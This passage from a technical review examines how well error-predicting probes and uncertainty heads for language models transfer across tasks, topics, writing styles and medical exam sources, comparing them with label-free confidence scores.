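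Raw scores therefore fail most clearly on long answers, and a calibrator fitted to the task can help most there. Long answers are also the hardest to judge as right or wrong. In a small check, one of the researchers compared 50 pairs of XSum summaries. Agreement with this person's preferences, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, was 0.32 for AlignScore and 0.52 for GPT-5 used as a judge. Both figures have large uncertainty.

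The results depended considerably on the grader. With Llama on PubmedQA, a probe trained on GPT-5's grades had a PRR of 0.69 when GPT-5 also graded the test. When trained on other tasks instead, it still had a PRR of 0.46. But when AlignScore graded the test, even a probe trained on GPT-5's grades for PubmedQA had a PRR of −0.08. The two graders evidently measure different things. AlignScore, for example, gives low grades to answers that say only yes or no. Some of the apparent failure to transfer on long answers may therefore come from the grades.

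### What helped probes to transfer

The choice of layer mattered more on new tasks than on the training task. Stacey and colleagues compared layers in six models, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA. On the training dataset, the middle layer's PRR was about 0.05 higher than the last layer's. After training on a different task, PRR was 0.20 for the middle layer and 0.05 for the last. In Qwen-2.5-3B, however, the best layer was eight layers past the middle.

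Averaging hidden states over all the answer's tokens also helped when the probe was tested on a new task. After training on a different task, the probe had a PRR of 0.20 with averaging and 0.08 with only the last token. When it was trained and tested on the same dataset, the two methods gave almost the same result. A team that tested its probe only on the training task would therefore have little reason to prefer the middle layer or the average.

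More complicated networks didn't transfer better. Nor did more labels from the same sources make much difference, as the results for the middle layer of Llama show:

| Training examples | Same dataset | Nine others | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3,600 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 7,200 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The dip at 3,600 examples is probably noise, since each figure in the table seems to come from one training run. Over five runs with 1,800 examples, the PRR after training on a different task averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

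Linear probes still worked on every dataset when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on that same dataset. So the hidden states contained information about errors on every task, but how that information related to correctness differed between tasks. This explains why labels from the new task help when more labels from the old task don't.

### Falling back on the raw score

Stacey and colleagues also propose a method that trusts the probe less as answers get further from the training data. It measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new answer from the training examples and finds R, the answer's rank by distance among them, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then ranks the test answers by the probe and by sequence probability, and averages the two ranks with the weight

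weight of sequence probability = min(1, R + 0.5).

An answer with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe. The probe has no influence when R is above 0.5.

On short answers with Llama, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 on the training dataset, compared with 0.63 for the probe and 0.57 for sequence probability. Its PRR was 0.61 when the training data came from nine other datasets, and 0.57 in the remaining three tests, the same as sequence probability alone. The combination transfers well mainly because it stops using the probe. But on long answers, it falls back on a score that carries almost no information. With Gemma, its PRR on the training datasets was 0.03, compared with 0.32 for the probe.

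### Uncertainty heads

Probes can transfer well when only the topic changes. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained "uncertainty heads", small transformer networks that use a language model's internal signals to estimate whether each claim in a text is false. A head has about 10 million parameters and adds about 5% to the running time.

When trained on biographies written by Mistral 7B, the head beat label-free scores at finding unsupported claims in texts about seven other topics, such as cities, films and inventions. GPT-4o split the texts into claims and labelled them. The head's AUPRC averaged 0.44 over the new topics, compared with 0.28 for the best label-free score, 0.35 for a probe on hidden states and 0.15 for random guessing. A head trained on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B also beat the label-free scores in Russian,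 Chinese and German, by 0.09 to 0.13 AUPRC.

Shelmanov and colleagues chose attention weights and token probabilities as inputs because hidden states made the head overfit. On new biographies, the head had an AUPRC of 0.64 with the chosen inputs, 0.58 with hidden states alone, and 0.59 with the two sets combined. With hidden states, the head began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while attention-based heads sometimes had not overfit after ten. Shelmanov and colleagues suggest that hidden states hold a lot of information about the subject matter, which the head can memorize.

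Stacey and colleagues got very different results with the same design, the third row of their table for short answers. After training on nine other datasets, its PRR with Llama was 0.17, compared with 0.46 for middle-layer hidden states. The two studies differ in at least three ways:

- Shelmanov and colleagues changed the topic or language but always asked for the same kind of factual text, while Stacey and colleagues changed the kind of question or the whole task.
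- Stacey and colleagues applied the head to whole answers instead of single claims.
- Stacey and colleagues had 1,800 labels, while the largest set of biographies had 3,300 texts. At the rate of 24 claims per text in another of the datasets, that would be about 78,000 labelled claims.

The first difference probably matters most. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that claims of good transfer often came from easier tests. They found no strong baseline that used the model's output probabilities in 46% of the studies.

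### Style, specialty and source in medicine

Even within one task, some changes hurt a probe's performance more than others. Mishra and colleagues paired each of 500 American medical licensing exam questions from MedQA with a right and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and casual internet language. They trained the probe, a logistic regression on one hidden state, only on the textbook-prose statements. The table shows the average drop in AUROC across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

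| What changed | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Exam questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probes had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.60 on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. To test whether the question format caused the low scores, the researchers rewrote 100 of the questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers. AUROC stayed at 0.56. They suspect that the cause is how exam authors write wrong answers, but they reached this explanation by elimination and didn't test it.

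The effect of style may be larger than the table suggests. For each style, the researchers reported results from the layer that did best on that style's own test statements. A team with no labels in that style couldn't choose the layer this way. Other ways of choosing it gave average falls of 0.08 to 0.16. A fall of 0.16 exceeds the one on MMLU but not the one on MedMCQA.

Training on a mixture of all four styles recovered about 0.06 of the loss on the three new styles and lowered performance on textbook prose by at most 0.03. On 84 real questions from patients, the textbook probe had an AUROC of 0.70 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.54 with the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B.

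The probe can be compared with three label-free scores across the four styles. Its AUROC was 0.13 to 0.31 higher than token entropy's and 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of agreement among sampled replies. These two scores may be poorly suited to the test because the model judges statements that someone else wrote, and a model can be just as certain that a statement is false as that it is true.

P(True), which does suit the test, did much better. The probe scored 0.05 and 0.04 higher than P(True) with the two Gemma models, but matched it on Llama-3-8B and was within 0.01 of it on Qwen2.5-7B. With these two larger models, P(True) also dropped less when the style changed, by 0.06 compared with about 0.10 for the probe. A team using either of them could therefore get nearly the same ranking without labels, though the probe needs only one pass and no generated text.

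### Learning from a score instead of from labels

A probe can also be trained without correctness labels if it learns to predict a raw score. In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) sample several answers to a question, group them by meaning and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as an extra option. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. They then train a probe to predict this score from a hidden state, so the extra samples are no longer needed once the probe is trained.

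Using about 7,000 TriviaQA questions, Cao and colleagues compared their probe, which is trained without correctness labels, with one trained on those labels. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two had similar Brier scores on other TriviaQA questions, but the probe trained without correctness labels did substantially better on Natural Questions. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that their score is closer to the model's internal uncertainty. But the difference in Brier scores could also arise because a probe trained on correctness labels learns how accurate the model is on TriviaQA, and so will be overconfident if the model is less accurate on Natural Questions. AUROC would show whether their probe was also better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on Natural Questions.

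### Reasoning models and closed models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier that answer directly. Ostmeier and colleagues included three Qwen3 models and Gemma-4-12B, which are newer and write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a hidden-state probe on some domains and tested it on others. Its AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.736 for their average attention spread score, which needs no labels. They conclude that training a probe helps within a domain but adds nothing when the domain changes.

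Among the reasoning models, attention spread was the best label-free score for the three Qwen3 models, but a score based on the flow of information between layers was best for Gemma-4-12B. Even a team that doesn't train a calibrator should therefore test several raw scores on its own model. The largest model in these tests has 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the results hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

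Customers can't run such tests on models offered only through an API, because these services don't expose hidden states or attention weights. If a service also doesn't provide token probabilities, customers can't use Cao and colleagues' score, and they can fit a calibrator only to the text and to agreement among sampled answers. With open models, a team can read all of these signals, but hidden states differ between models. Shelmanov and colleagues train a separate head for each model, so a team that switches models would normally need new labelled answers to train a new head.
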